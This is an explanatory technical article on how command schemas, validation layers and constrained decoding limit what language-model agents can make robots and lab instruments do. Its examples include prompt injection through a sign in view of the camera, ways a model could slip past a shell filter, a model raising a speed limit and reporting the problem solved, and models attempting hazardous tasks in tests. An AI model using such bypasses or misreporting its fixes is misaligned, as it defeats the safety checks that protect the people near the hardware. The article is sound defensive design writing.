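# Command schemas and validation layers between language models and actuators

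## How a language model's output reaches a motor

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop, reading observations and requesting actions. Engineers connect such agents to robots and laboratory instruments, which act through actuators, devices such as motors, valves and heaters that turn a signal into a physical effect. The model outputs text, and a chain of other programs either converts that text into signals that drive the actuators or rejects it.

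The command schema and the validation layer determine much of what a language model can make a motor do. A command schema is a machine-readable list of the available commands and the arguments, types and ranges each accepts. A validation layer is deterministic software outside the model that accepts or refuses each requested command before it is executed. "Deterministic" means that the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer, which is not guaranteed with a language model.

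The example throughout is an invented wheeled robot that weighs 20 kg and brakes at 0.5 m/s². Its motors can drive it at up to 1.5 m/s. The language model can move it only with the command `drive(distance_m, speed_mps)`, which accepts distances from -1.0 to 1.0 m (negative means backwards) and speeds from 0.05 to 0.30 m/s.

### From a sentence to a motor current

Someone next to the robot says "move a little closer to the table". A speech recogniser turns the sound into text. The agent's software passes that text to the model with a camera image and a description of the `drive` operation. The model then generates a tool call, which is a structured request that names an operation and its arguments for other software to carry out. The call might be `drive` with a distance of 0.3 m and a speed of 0.15 m/s.

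The model produced thirty centimetres as a figure that fits "a little". Nobody specified that distance, and no program calculated it from the gap to the table. Another model might have produced 0.1 or 0.8 metres. In *ROSClaw*, Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues (2026) connected several language models to the same physical robot and gave them the same phrase, "shake and bake", an American idiom for hurrying up. With the same tools and speed limits, one model made the robot oscillate rapidly and then surge forward, while another made it sway slowly sideways.

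Generating the tool call is the slow step, which Cardenas and colleagues put at 1 to 3 seconds. In *Physical Agentic AI*, Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026) measured average planning times of about 1.1 to 3.0 seconds for a small model that divided work between two robots.

The validation layer then checks that the call follows its rules, which require a distance between -1.0 and 1.0 and a speed between 0.05 and 0.30. A processor makes comparisons like these in microseconds. If every check passes, the layer hands the command to the software that executes it, a step called dispatch.

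From there the command travels through ROS 2, the second version of the Robot Operating System, which is widely used software for passing messages between a robot's programs. Transport takes little time. Cardenas and colleagues give less than 1 millisecond on a local network, 5 to 10 over a WebSocket connection and 20 to 100 over a remote peer-to-peer link. A motion program on the robot receives "0.3 m at 0.15 m/s" and turns it into a stream of velocity messages, each containing the target speed for that instant. The example command in *Moving the Robot*, iRobot Education's manual page for its small Create 3 teaching robot, sends one every 50 milliseconds.

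The stream ends at a microcontroller, a small computer that drives motors and reads sensors directly, running a program called firmware. On the invented robot, the firmware receives the target of 0.15 m/s, reads each wheel's actual speed from a sensor, and raises or lowers the motor voltage to reduce the difference. A higher voltage drives more current through the motor's windings, which produces more torque. If the edge of a carpet slows the left wheel to 0.12 m/s, the firmware raises the voltage on its next pass through this loop, without involving any program further up. TU Delft's *Topics*, a page in a robotics course manual, mentions vehicles that measure the speed of each wheel a thousand times a second or more, so a pass can take a millisecond.

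The model responds too slowly to supervise the movements it chooses. A movement of 0.3 m at 0.15 m/s lasts about two seconds, during which the wheel loop runs about 2,000 times and the model produces perhaps one new response. In the 1 to 3 seconds that a response takes, a robot at the schema's top speed of 0.30 m/s covers 0.3 to 0.9 m. At the motors' full 1.5 m/s, it would cover 1.5 to 4.5 m. Any protection that has to act within a tenth of a second therefore has to sit somewhere below the model.

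### Topics, services and actions

ROS 2 programs communicate in three ways, and they differ in what a client can do once a request has gone out.

A topic is a named message stream that any number of programs can publish to or receive from. Velocity commands usually travel on a topic named `cmd_vel`, as messages of type Twist. According to the ROS 2 documentation's *Understanding topics*, a Twist holds two vectors of three numbers each, one for linear and one for rotational speed. To drive the invented robot straight ahead, a program publishes a Twist whose first number is 0.15 and whose other five are zero. It keeps publishing because robots commonly need a steady stream of commands to keep moving. The Create 3, for example, executes the last message until a fixed timeout runs out, so it stops if the sending program crashes or the connection drops.

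Sender and receiver must use the same message type, but this constrains only the message's form. A Twist message specifying 1.5 m/s is as well formed as one specifying 0.15 m/s. The ROS 2 documentation's *Topics* also describes topics as anonymous, so a receiver ordinarily acts on a message regardless of which program sent it.

A service is a request with a reply. The ROS 2 documentation's *Services* gives the example of a program that receives two numbers and returns their sum. The client generally waits for the answer, so a service should return quickly. The documentation rules out services for long processes that something may need to interrupt, which would include driving up to a table.

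A ROS 2 action suits a long-running command better than a service does. The client sends a goal, receives feedback during the work and a result at the end, and can cancel in between. In their design article for ROS 2 actions, Biggs, Perron and Loretz (2019) single out the progress feedback as the difference from a service. The program that carries out the goal can also abort it, and its developer decides what happens if a second goal arrives during the first. The simulated turtle in the ROS 2 documentation's *Understanding actions* drops the first goal, but the tutorial warns readers not to assume that every robot does the same.

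The Create 3 has an action, `drive_distance`, that closely resembles the invented `drive` command. According to iRobot Education's *Create® 3 Drive Goals*, it accepts a distance and a maximum speed, for example 0.5 m at up to 0.15 m/s. A sudden drop in the floor or a stalled wheel cancels the goal, but other obstacles may not. In that case, unless a person steps in, the robot keeps bumping into the obstacle until its wheels have slipped far enough for odometry, its running estimate of its own position, to show the full distance. The robot can therefore count a valid command as completed without having travelled the requested distance.

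### Why the request is only a proposal

Liu and colleagues treat the model's plan "strictly as a proposal". This is sensible because a tool call can go wrong in at least four ways, most of which can't be seen in the call itself.

The model can misread the scene. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that receives a camera image, a map from a laser distance sensor and a human instruction, and lists partial or misleading sensor input among the causes of unsafe behaviour. If a table is 0.25 m away but the model judges it to be 0.5 m away, the call to move 0.3 m can be correctly formed and still drive the robot into a table leg.

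A language model can also invent a command that the robot can't carry out. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a simulated drone searched for a victim and a wheeled rover then drove to the position the drone had found. The robots had predefined skills, and other software worked out the detailed motions for each skill. When the model's prompt listed these skills, 96% of its planned steps corresponded to something the robots could do, compared with 51% without the list.

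Giving the model a list of skills prevents most invention, but it changes the errors that remain. In a second test, on software stand-ins for a humanoid and a four-legged robot, Liu and colleagues asked for a red cube to be taken to "the rooftop helipad", a place the system did not have. Without the list, the model made up a skill. With the list, it chose a real skill but kept the impossible destination. With the full register of skills, places and rules, it sent the robot to a different place that did exist. The last error is arguably the most troublesome of the three for a checker.

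 Every name in that plan is valid, so a check of names alone lets it through.

A model can also get numbers wrong. Liu and colleagues corrupted the drone's report of the victim's position so that it contained no usable figure. Without a gate, the model picked an approximate position out of the surrounding text and sent the rover there. On the invented robot, the range check would catch an error that changed 0.3 m to 3.0 m, but not one that changed it to 0.8 m.

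The fourth cause is prompt injection, in which material the model reads, such as a sign in view of the camera, contains hidden instructions that the model may follow. The model receives both the owner's request and the words on the sign as input, and the resulting tool call looks the same whichever prompted it. In their review of earlier work, Zhang and colleagues describe published attacks that led robots run by language models to carry out harmful physical actions.

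A check is still needed even when the rules are written into the prompt. Liu and colleagues ran 20 drone-and-rover scenarios, eight of them with a planted fault, using the same prompt with and without a deterministic gate between the model's plan and the robots. Without the gate, 23% of dispatches were invalid. All eight faulty steps were dispatched, and six of them moved a simulated robot. With the gate, none were dispatched. The 23% figure does not show how often invalid dispatches would occur in ordinary use, because the experimenters planted most of the problems and the model was small. A stronger model might well handle the helipad better, but it still could not confirm a position that the drone had not yet measured when the plan was made.

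Models also differ in how often their requests exceed the permitted limits. Cardenas and colleagues gave four models prompts such as "Go as fast as you can" and found that this rate differed by a factor of up to 4.8. An operator who swaps models may change the rate without noticing, which is a reason to keep the limits in software that stays the same when the model changes.

### Authority, least privilege and complete mediation

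A model's authority is the set of physical effects it can cause through its interfaces. The definition leaves out intent because the motors respond only to the command. A misread image and a malicious sign can lead to the same `drive` call and the same movement. On the invented robot, one call can move 20 kg at most one metre, at no more than 0.30 m/s. Ten calls can move it ten metres, because the schema limits each call but not the total distance. A model with shell access, or with permission to run code it has written, may have far more authority than its listed commands give it.

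*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for shared computers. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The same principle supports a lower speed limit for a robot approaching a table, which does not need to move at 1.5 m/s. At that speed the hypothetical robot has 22.5 joules of kinetic energy. At 0.30 m/s it has 0.9 joules, so the lower limit cuts the energy of a collision by a factor of 25, and the only drawback is that the task takes longer.

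The principle of complete mediation is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." A speed limit on `cmd_vel` achieves little if the model can publish to a second velocity topic or change the robot's settings. Cardenas and colleagues prevented such bypasses on their wheeled robot. Their software let the model publish velocities, send navigation goals and read sensors, but blocked service calls and parameter changes.

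Saltzer and Schroeder add that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is difficult with anonymous topics. They also say designers should be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A plan that was safe a minute ago may not be safe now that someone has moved a chair, so Liu and colleagues' gate checks each step again immediately before dispatch. Saltzer and Schroeder describe their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, and the principles concern access to information. A robot's movement continues for seconds after the check that allowed it, so the robot also needs limits that act after that check.

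### The older separation of planning from execution

Roboticists separated planning from execution well before they began using language models. Liu and colleagues trace their design to architectures such as ATLANTIS and AuRA, and to the three-layer pattern that became dominant. That pattern has three parts: a deliberative planner at the top, a sequencing layer in the middle and a behavioural controller at the bottom. This lets a robot react quickly even when planning is slow. Over time the middle layer grew into the task executive, software that dispatches actions, checks their preconditions and handles failures.

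A language model takes the planner's place in this scheme. Classical planners chose actions from a fixed vocabulary, so an action such as "pick up the red cup" might fail because the cup was out of reach, but it always referred to something the robot could attempt. A language model can write "carefully organize the workspace", which corresponds to none of the robot's capabilities. The executive therefore has to check that a command matches a capability before it checks whether the robot can carry it out now.

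### The checks in order

The call for 0.3 m at 0.15 m/s meets these checks on its way to the wheels:

1. Form: the schema contains a command named `drive`, and both arguments are numbers within its ranges.
2. State and surroundings: the robot is ready to move, and the floor ahead is free for long enough.
3. Task: someone entitled to give orders asked for a movement towards this table.
4. ROS 2 interface: the command leaves through a permitted topic or action, and no other route bypasses the checks.
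5. Motion: a runtime monitor, software that watches the robot as it moves, slows or stops it when a limit is near.
6. Microcontroller and motor drive: the firmware limits speed and current, and a watchdog, a timer that triggers a safe state, stops the motors when expected messages no longer arrive.

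## How the choice of commands sets what a model can do

Before any of these checks can run, a developer has to decide which commands the model may request. The invented robot lets the model request one command. If it instead gave the model a command line on its onboard computer, the model could bypass most of the checks by reaching the motors through other routes.

Most designs resemble one of five interfaces. The table shows what each would look like on the invented robot if the developer added no further protection, such as a separate user account for the model.

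| Interface | Files and network | Robot's settings | Validation layer | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Everything the user account can open | Can change them | Can stop, edit or bypass it | Up to the motors' 1.5 m/s |
| Generated code in an ordinary interpreter | Same as the shell | Can change them | Can stop, edit or bypass it | Up to 1.5 m/s |
| Generic ROS 2 access | Only what a ROS 2 program exposes | Can change many of them | Can bypass it, perhaps reconfigure it | Up to 1.5 m/s |
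| Bounded primitive, `drive` | None | None | Every request goes through it | A straight line, at most 1 m per call and 0.30 m/s |
| Named destination, `go_to` | None | None | Every request goes through it | Listed places only, by a route and at a speed that other software picks |

### From a shell to a named destination

A shell is a program that runs typed commands on a computer, and a model with shell access can do whatever the user account it runs under can do. If that account also runs the robot's ROS 2 programs, the model can delete their files, install software, open network connections or stop the validation layer. It may also be able to bypass ROS 2 by writing directly to the port that leads to the microcontroller. This can go wrong even if nobody intends harm. For example, a model asked to find out why the robot is so slow might discover the 0.30 m/s limit in a configuration file,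 raise it, and report the problem as solved.

With generated code, the developer describes some functions to the model, the model writes a program that calls them, and an interpreter runs it. Liang, Huang and colleagues presented an early example, Code as Policies, in 2022. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) summarises it as a method that composes a robot's predefined functions into executable programs. Because a program can contain conditions and loops, one response from the model can cover many movements.

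Generated Python code can do more than call the functions listed in the prompt, however. An ordinary interpreter also runs code that opens files, contacts a server, or loads the ROS 2 library and publishes a velocity. Generated code can therefore do about as much as a shell unless the developer confines the interpreter, for example to a process that cannot reach the network or the robot's files and can connect only to the validation layer.

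Generic ROS 2 access is narrower, though a short tool list can make it look narrower than it is. Developers often connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A generic MCP server for ROS 2 might offer only three tools: list the topics, publish a message to a topic, and call a service. Such a server is convenient for experiments because it needs little adaptation between robots. But because the topic's name is an argument, a single `publish` tool covers every topic on the robot. The schema can confirm that a Twist message contains six numbers and still accept a speed of 1.5 m/s.

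ROS 2 programs also commonly let other programs change their parameters through services. If the validation layer is a ROS 2 program that keeps its maximum speed in a parameter, a model with a general `call_service` tool may be able to raise the maximum and then send a command that passes. ROSClaw blocks service calls and parameter changes for reasons like this. A model with `call_service` can no longer edit files or browse the web, unless one of the robot's services does those things, but it can still command all of the robot's motion.

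A movement primitive, a predefined motion with a few adjustable parameters, restricts the model far more. Through `drive`, the model cannot access a file, a setting or a second velocity topic, and it cannot choose a speed of 0.5 m/s. It also cannot turn the robot, follow a curve or speed up partway, which makes it considerably less useful for ordinary tasks.

With narrow commands, the model specifies a result and other software works out the motion. A command such as `go_to("charging dock")` contains no distance or speed. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* takes this approach with a robot arm. The model may refer to objects and set a skill's parameters within bounds, but it never supplies a pose or a path.

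A short list of skills can still have large effects. One `go_to` call might send the robot 30 metres through two doorways, while one `drive` call moves it a metre at most. The model makes fewer decisions, but a bad one can still be serious. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (2026), Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues put Claude models in control of a simulated robot in everyday situations designed to expose failures. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. On a robot with a `bring(object, person)` skill, that would take a single, correctly formed request.

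### Why a filter on shell commands is weaker

A developer who wants to keep the shell might put a filter in front of it that refuses any string containing `cmd_vel`, the name of the velocity topic. The model could join the name from two halves, so the whole word never appears in the string. It could also decode the name from another notation or read it from a file. Or it could write a script in one request and run it in the next, so the second request contains only a file name. A model may do some of this without trying to evade the filter, simply because its first attempt failed and it tried another way.

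Adding more patterns to the filter does not fix this, because a shell string is a program and the filter has to predict what that program will do. Henry Rice's 1953 theorem shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever do a particular thing, such as publish a velocity. A filter can refuse every program it cannot prove harmless, but it then refuses many useful programs too, and what it lets through amounts to an allowlist, a list of permitted commands with everything else refused.

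An allowlist of shell programs is better than a list of forbidden words, but it can also be bypassed. The standard `find` program searches for files, but it can also start another program for each file it finds. A model allowed to run `find` with any arguments can therefore run most other programs on the computer.

With `drive`, the validation layer reads a command name, a distance and a speed, and the model's output never reaches an interpreter. If the developer allows steps of 0.01 m and 0.01 m/s, the 201 distances and 26 speeds give 5,226 possible commands, few enough for a tester to try them all. By comparison, there are about 10¹⁹⁸ possible strings of 100 ordinary keyboard characters. The model can still write a request to delete the robot's files, but the schema has no command for it, so the layer rejects it without checking whether it is harmful.

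A fixed set of commands limits what a model can do only if the commands' arguments are restricted too. If a `go_to` command accepts any text as its destination, and its implementation pastes that text into a shell command, the model can use the destination to run other shell commands.

### One command and many commands

The schema's speed range limits the robot's kinetic energy in a collision to 0.9 J, compared with 22.5 J at the motors' full speed. Kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. The robot would gain 0.9 J by falling about 5 millimetres and 22.5 J by falling about 11 centimetres.

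This ceiling depends on facts the schema does not contain. For example, a 10 kg load on the robot raises it from 0.9 J to 1.35 J. The ceiling also covers only the moment of contact. If the robot traps a hand against a wall and its motors keep pushing, the force on the hand depends on motor torque, which a speed range does not limit.

The schema does not limit the total distance travelled over repeated calls. A one-metre movement at 0.30 m/s takes 3.3 seconds, so even with the model's pauses between calls, the robot can travel roughly 570 to 830 metres in an hour. If a staircase begins 2.5 m ahead, the third call takes the robot over the edge. Similarly, if a laboratory pump dispenses at most 1 ml per command, the eleventh full dose will overflow a 10 ml tube. Only a check that keeps a record of earlier calls can catch this, and it belongs with the rules about the authorised task.

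Commands that are harmless one at a time can also combine into a harmful act. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports a September 2026 test by Robocurve, a company that measures the abilities of robots. Two language models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, received camera images and moved a pair of arms through tool calls that gave arm positions. Robocurve's tasks included putting a screwdriver into a toaster and pouring containers labelled bleach and ammonia into one cup. The two models attempted 158 of 160 trials, excluding a task that involved stabbing a doll. Across all the tasks, they completed a little over half of the trials they attempted.

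An interface that accepts only arm positions is narrower than a shell, since the model cannot use it to access files. The model can still use it to do nearly anything that two arms can do on a table. A range check would accept both a gripper position above a plate and one above a toaster. With a skill such as `place(object, destination)`, the developer could leave the toaster off the list of destinations, so that the model would have no valid command for placing an object there.

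### Primitives whose shape the model sets

`drive` has two parameters and one kind of path. Some primitives give the model much more freedom over the motion without going back to code. In *Language Movement Primitives* (2026), Dai, Christie and colleagues let a language model choose the parameters of a dynamic movement primitive, an equation that roboticists have long used to describe smooth motions towards a goal. For each direction in which the robot's hand can move, the equation is:

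T²·a = α·(β·(g − x) − T·v) + f

Here x is the hand's position in that direction, v its velocity, a its acceleration and g the goal. The term g − x acts like a spring that pulls the hand towards the goal, and the term with v acts like a damper that resists fast motion. The positive constants α and β set how strongly these terms act. A larger T makes the movement slower. Without f, the hand would glide to the goal.

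The forcing term f bends the path on the way:

f = z · (w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + … + wₙψₙ) / (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψₙ)

Each ψ is a bell-shaped curve centred on a different moment of the movement, and its weight w sets how hard it pushes the hand near that moment. A large positive weight in the vertical direction halfway through lifts the hand over an obstacle. The factor z = exp(−γs³) fades out the pushing, where s is the fraction of the planned time that has passed and γ sets how fast z falls. Because s is cubed, z stays close to one early on and drops towards the end, leaving the spring to bring the hand to g.

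The model chooses the weights for three directions of movement, rotation about the vertical axis and the gripper. It also chooses how far above the target object the movement ends and at what angle. Other software finds the object in the camera image and supplies the rest of the goal. The model does not output T, α or β.

Dai and colleagues describe the robot as guaranteed to converge on the goal, whatever the weights. This is useful because poorly chosen weights cannot send the motion off indefinitely. (Strictly, a small push remains at the end, because their z levels off at exp(−γ) rather than zero.) The guarantee covers only where the motion ends, so the robot can still hit a vase on the way. If the camera software gets the cup's position wrong, the hand will reliably converge on the wrong place.

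The equation lets a developer bound the path by restricting the weights. Since f is a weighted average multiplied by a number no greater than one, it cannot exceed the largest weight. If α is at least 4β, the spring does not overshoot, and f can displace the planned path by no more than the largest weight divided by αβ. For example, if α = 20 and β = 5, a validation layer that caps every weight at 10 keeps the path within 0.10 m of the path without f in each direction. The layer can check the weights by comparing numbers, but it could not check a program that way.

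Dai and colleagues tested such primitives on 31 tabletop tasks with a real seven-jointed arm, running five trials per task. A trial failed if any step failed or the arm hit something. The primitives succeeded in 54% of trials on the first attempt. TrajGen, a rival method in which the same language model writes code that generates a dense list of waypoints, succeeded in 35%. π0.5, a model trained on robot data, succeeded in 28% after they fine-tuned it on five demonstrations of each task. The paper's headline figure of 65% includes up to three plain-language corrections from a person watching, so 54% is the fairer comparison.

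The averages hide that the better interface depended on the task. When the instruction was to wipe a plate, the primitives succeeded in 80% of trials and the code in none. When it was to draw a circle or a five-pointed star, the code succeeded every time and the primitives never did, even with corrections. Dai and colleagues say that TrajGen struggles with curved motion, which fits its failure on the plate but not its success on the circle. A more likely explanation is that a circle is easy to write as a formula when the instruction names one, while the primitives' motion, which ends by settling at a goal, suits wiping and grasping better than drawing. With five trials per task, the percentages are rough, but a gap between five successes and none is unlikely to be due to chance.

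The primitives also reduced the robot's dependence on the slow model. In five tasks, somebody moved the target during the motion, and tracking software updated g without querying the model again. The robot succeeded in 48% of those trials, compared with none for TrajGen, whose waypoints were fixed in advance. New obstacles were harder to handle because the weights had to change, and the model could supply new ones only about once every three seconds, which was sometimes too late.

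### Code within a bounded path

Oelerich, Hartl-Nesic and Kugi (2025), in *Language-guided Manipulator Motion Planning with Bounded Task Space*, place the limit on the arm's motion. Their language model, together with a vision model, writes Python code that calls a path planner. The planner lays out a path of straight segments and sets bounds around it. A second program then moves the arm and must keep it within those bounds.

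That second program is BoundMPC. It uses model predictive control, which means it repeatedly plans a short stretch of motion, carries out the beginning and plans again. *BoundMPC*, by Oelerich, Beck and colleagues, describes how the bounds limit how far the arm may stray sideways from the path, and how they can differ from side to side. If a wall stands to the left, the arm might have 2 cm of room on the left and 10 cm on the right. Within these bounds, the program can choose an efficient motion.

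So the model can still use loops, conditions and arithmetic, and could presumably draw a circle, while the planner limits the space the arm may use. The corridor is only as reliable as the obstacle information used to compute it. It also confines only the arm's movement, so the developer still has to confine the interpreter. A program that can open a network connection, or send joint commands without going through the planner, has the same authority as generated code in general.

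### The Model Hardware Standard

The same questions apply to laboratory instruments, whose actuators include heaters and pumps rather than wheels. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a shared specification that agents use to operate devices such as microscopes, liquid handlers and robotic arms.

Under the standard, each device has a driver, software that translates between the computer and the hardware. The driver offers simple `read` operations, which return something, such as the current temperature, and `write` operations, which set something, such as the target temperature. Users can add tags in ordinary language for facts missing from the code, such as the weight of an arm. The driver uses the operations and tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can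 adjust and which safety limits apply. An agent new to the device reads this file first.

The list of writable items and the range allowed for each determine what an agent can change with `read` and `write` commands. Whoever writes the driver decides both. For example, a driver may accept target temperatures only from 20 to 60 °C. If it also lists the maximum temperature as writable, the agent can raise the maximum and then set a target above 60 °C.

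An agent can reach the driver through MCP, through the command line, or through code files that chain many operations together. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI* (Forlini, 2026) describes the standard as built on MCP, while Anthropic and *What is Anthropic's MHS and why does it matter for Physical AI* (Shivam) present MCP as one of three routes. The difference matters for safety because a limit set in an MCP server does not apply to a command sent from a code file.

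To apply on every route, the limits must be enforced where the routes meet, in the driver or below it. The driver must also be the only program that can open the device. An agent with a general command line may find the manufacturer's control program on the same computer, or the port that the driver uses, and only the operating system's permissions can stop it from using them. The agent must also be unable to edit the driver or its limits. If a code file is running when an MCP call arrives, the driver has to check the commands from both against the same current state, because two commands that are acceptable separately may be unacceptable together.

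Anthropic says that users can write the tags in the reference file themselves or talk to an agent that interviews them about their equipment. Its announcement refers to limits that "will be enforced" but does not name the component that enforces them. If the driver enforces what the tags contain, a misunderstanding in the interview becomes a wrong limit on the hardware. If the driver enforces something else, the file may describe limits that do not exist.

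In an early test of the checks, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University deliberately created six fault conditions, and MHS blocked all six before any hardware moved, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections*. The result is encouraging, but six faults on one set-up can't show whether the limits hold on all three routes. Digital Trends also reported that Anthropic had not announced a public schema, a firm date for an open-source release or a governance model, so outsiders cannot yet check the design.

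### What narrow commands cost

The invented robot cannot go round a table leg because it has no command for turning. The model can only drive up to the obstacle, back away from it or ask a person for help. Anyone who has to rescue the robot several times a day will reasonably want to give it more commands. People are also tempted to bypass an interface that blocks most useful work.

Nobody can list every useful action in advance, and some of the best results with agents come from actions no one had listed. The quantum computing company QuEra had spent months on a script that brings a laser back to its exact frequency after a disturbance. Digital Trends reports that the script took 150 seconds and succeeded 58% of the time. Four instances of Claude reworked it overnight through MHS, and the new version took six seconds and succeeded in 99.3% of 700 blind trials. If the agents' only command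 had been `relock_laser()`, they could only have run the old script.

Code also makes fast sequences possible. For example, a robot might approach a table in steps of 5 cm and measure the gap after each one. Covering half a metre takes ten steps, or five seconds of driving at 0.10 m/s. Waiting for the model to respond before every step adds 10 to 30 seconds to that. A three-line loop removes nearly all of this delay and still reacts to every measurement, but it also removes the pause in which a model or a person might notice that something is wrong. If the distance sensor sticks at one value, the loop keeps issuing valid commands and driving the robot forward at up to 360 metres an hour.

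Wider access does not help when the model has misunderstood the problem. At the biotechnology company Genentech, Claude mistook errors caused by foam in protein samples for a software fault, and according to Digital Trends it retried the same command until people explained that the cause was physical. Shell access would have let Claude change more software without addressing the foam.

Developers can keep much of the benefit of code without giving the model access to a shell. They can let it write loops and conditions in an interpreter whose only connection to the outside is `drive`, so that the validation layer checks each call as if the model had made it directly. They can also separate developing a procedure from running it. Anthropic describes how Claude learned to align a laser by adjusting it and watching the beam through a camera, then wrote a script that did the whole alignment as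 a single command. A laboratory could supervise that kind of exploration, have a person review the script, and afterwards offer the model only the finished command with a few bounded parameters.

Adding commands one at a time, as they are needed, is slower but keeps it clear what the model has the authority to do. Each new command still has to be judged together with the existing ones. With `drive` alone, the invented robot can only move back and forth along one line. Adding `turn(angle_deg)` lets it reach any open spot on the floor, including a staircase that was previously off to one side, even though turning by itself moves the robot nowhere and seems safer than driving.

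## Writing a command schema and checking a command's form

The first check tests a command's form, using only the request itself. Models usually write tool calls in JSON, a text format of named fields and values. Developers usually describe the permitted calls in JSON Schema, a standard language for writing rules about JSON. A validator, which is an ordinary software library, compares each request with those rules.

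### A schema for `drive`

A first attempt at a schema for the invented robot might only name the fields and give their types:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "command": {"type": "string"},
    "distance": {"type": "number"},
    "speed": {"type": "number"}
  }
}
```

This schema accepts a command called `fly` and a speed of 1.5. It even accepts an empty request, because listing a field under `properties` sets the field's type without making the field compulsory. A fuller version closes these gaps:

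```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "schema_version": {"const": 1},
    "command": {"const": "drive"},
    "distance_m": {"type": "number", "minimum": -1.0, "maximum": 1.0},
    "speed_mps": {"type": "number", "minimum": 0.05, "maximum": 0.30}
  },
  "required": ["schema_version", "command", "distance_m", "speed_mps"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keyword `const` allows a single value, so `drive` is the only command. The field-name endings `_m` and `_mps` give the units, metres and metres per second, for both the model and the next programmer. The limits are inclusive, so 0.30 m/s is allowed. They apply only to numbers, so without `"type": "number"` the text "fast" would pass as a speed.

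The `required` line makes all four fields compulsory, and the last line rejects any field the schema does not list. This matters because a model might add a field such as `"stop_if_blocked": true`, which the robot has no code for. If the validator ignored that field, the robot would drive off without that protection.

The version number protects against requests written for an older schema. Suppose a developer changes `distance_m` to mean the gap the robot should leave in front of an obstacle. A script written before the change would still send valid numbers, but the robot would misinterpret them. If the developer also raises the version to 2, the validator rejects the old script's requests.

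The four requests below all have version 1, the command `drive` and a distance of 0.3. They differ only in the speed field.

| Speed field | Result |
|---|---|
| `"speed_mps": 0.15` | Accepted |
| `"speed_mps": 1.5` | Refused: above the maximum of 0.30 |
| `"speed_mp": 0.15` | Refused on two counts: `speed_mps` is missing and `speed_mp` is unknown |
| `"speed_mps": "0.15"` | Refused: the value is text, not a number |

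Models make the third kind of mistake. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) shows a model that wrote `PerPage` where the tool expected `perPage`. If `speed_mps` were optional and the schema allowed extra fields, a request that misspelt `speed_mps` would pass and the robot would drive at a default speed.

Converting text such as "0.15" into a number, as some validation libraries do by default, is risky because the conversion can accept text that contains more than a number. JavaScript's `parseFloat` turns "1 cm" into 1, which as a distance in metres would send the robot 100 times too far.

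### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding prevents a language model from writing a malformed request, whereas a validator refuses the request after the model has written it. The model produces text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or a few digits. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software picks one.

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes the extra step. Before the software picks the next token, a "completion engine" tests which tokens would keep the text within the rules. It sets the probability of all others to zero, and the software picks from the tokens that remain.

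Suppose the model has written `"speed_mps": ` and the rules limit the value to between 0.05 and 0.30. The engine masks the digit 1, because no number in that range starts with 1 (leaving aside scientific notation), and the quotation mark, because it would start a string. The model therefore can't write `1.5` or `"0.15"`. After `0.3`, the engine allows only more zeros or the end of the number.

The engine first has to turn the schema into a form it can test quickly. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) reports that this took 4 to 8 milliseconds with one library, while another averaged 2.0 to 4.9 seconds per model and took 19.5 seconds in the worst case. A robot with one fixed schema only has to do this once, but a robot whose list of destinations changes from room to room may have to repeat it each time the list changes.

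Chavan tested five models on 14 tasks. The models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on some robots. Without constraints, each model's output matched the schema on 11 to 14 of the tasks, and with constraints it matched on all 14. The constraints fully corrected some of the outputs. Two models had written the prices on a receipt as text, and when they were constrained to write numbers, they wrote the correct ones.

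Other errors remained even with constraints. One task called for a web search followed by an email, and the smallest model requested only the search, with or without constraints, because the schema did not require more than one call. Another model, under constraints, requested both and got full marks, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." The tasks were few and handmade, so the percentages matter less than the kinds of error that remained.

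*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result on a larger benchmark, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which compares the function and arguments in each call with the expected ones. Across four families of models, constraints improved the format of the calls rather than their accuracy. The Llama and Mistral models already formatted every call validly, and constraints did not improve their accuracy.

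Bigger models also get the form right more often than the content. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from documents into a given schema. GPT-5.4 produced valid output 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values matched the reference. Part of that gap comes from strict marking, which counted "United States" as wrong where the reference had "American". Newer models may get more values right, but that improvement would not come from using a schema.

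Researchers disagree about whether constraints make the content worse. Singh and colleagues cite earlier work in which required formats weakened models' reasoning, while Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, measured improvements of up to 4% on their tasks. A developer therefore needs to test the robot's own commands with and without constraints.

Constraints can also force a movement that nobody wanted. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) treats calling no tool when none applies as half of a model's job in choosing tools. If someone beside the invented robot says "nice table" and the grammar permits only a `drive` call, the model has to output a `drive` call with a distance. The developer should therefore allow replies that contain no command.

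According to *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a grammar meant for the model's final answer can prevent some models from generating the tags that open a tool call. The model then cannot request any command, including one that stops the robot.

### Which limits the providers enforce

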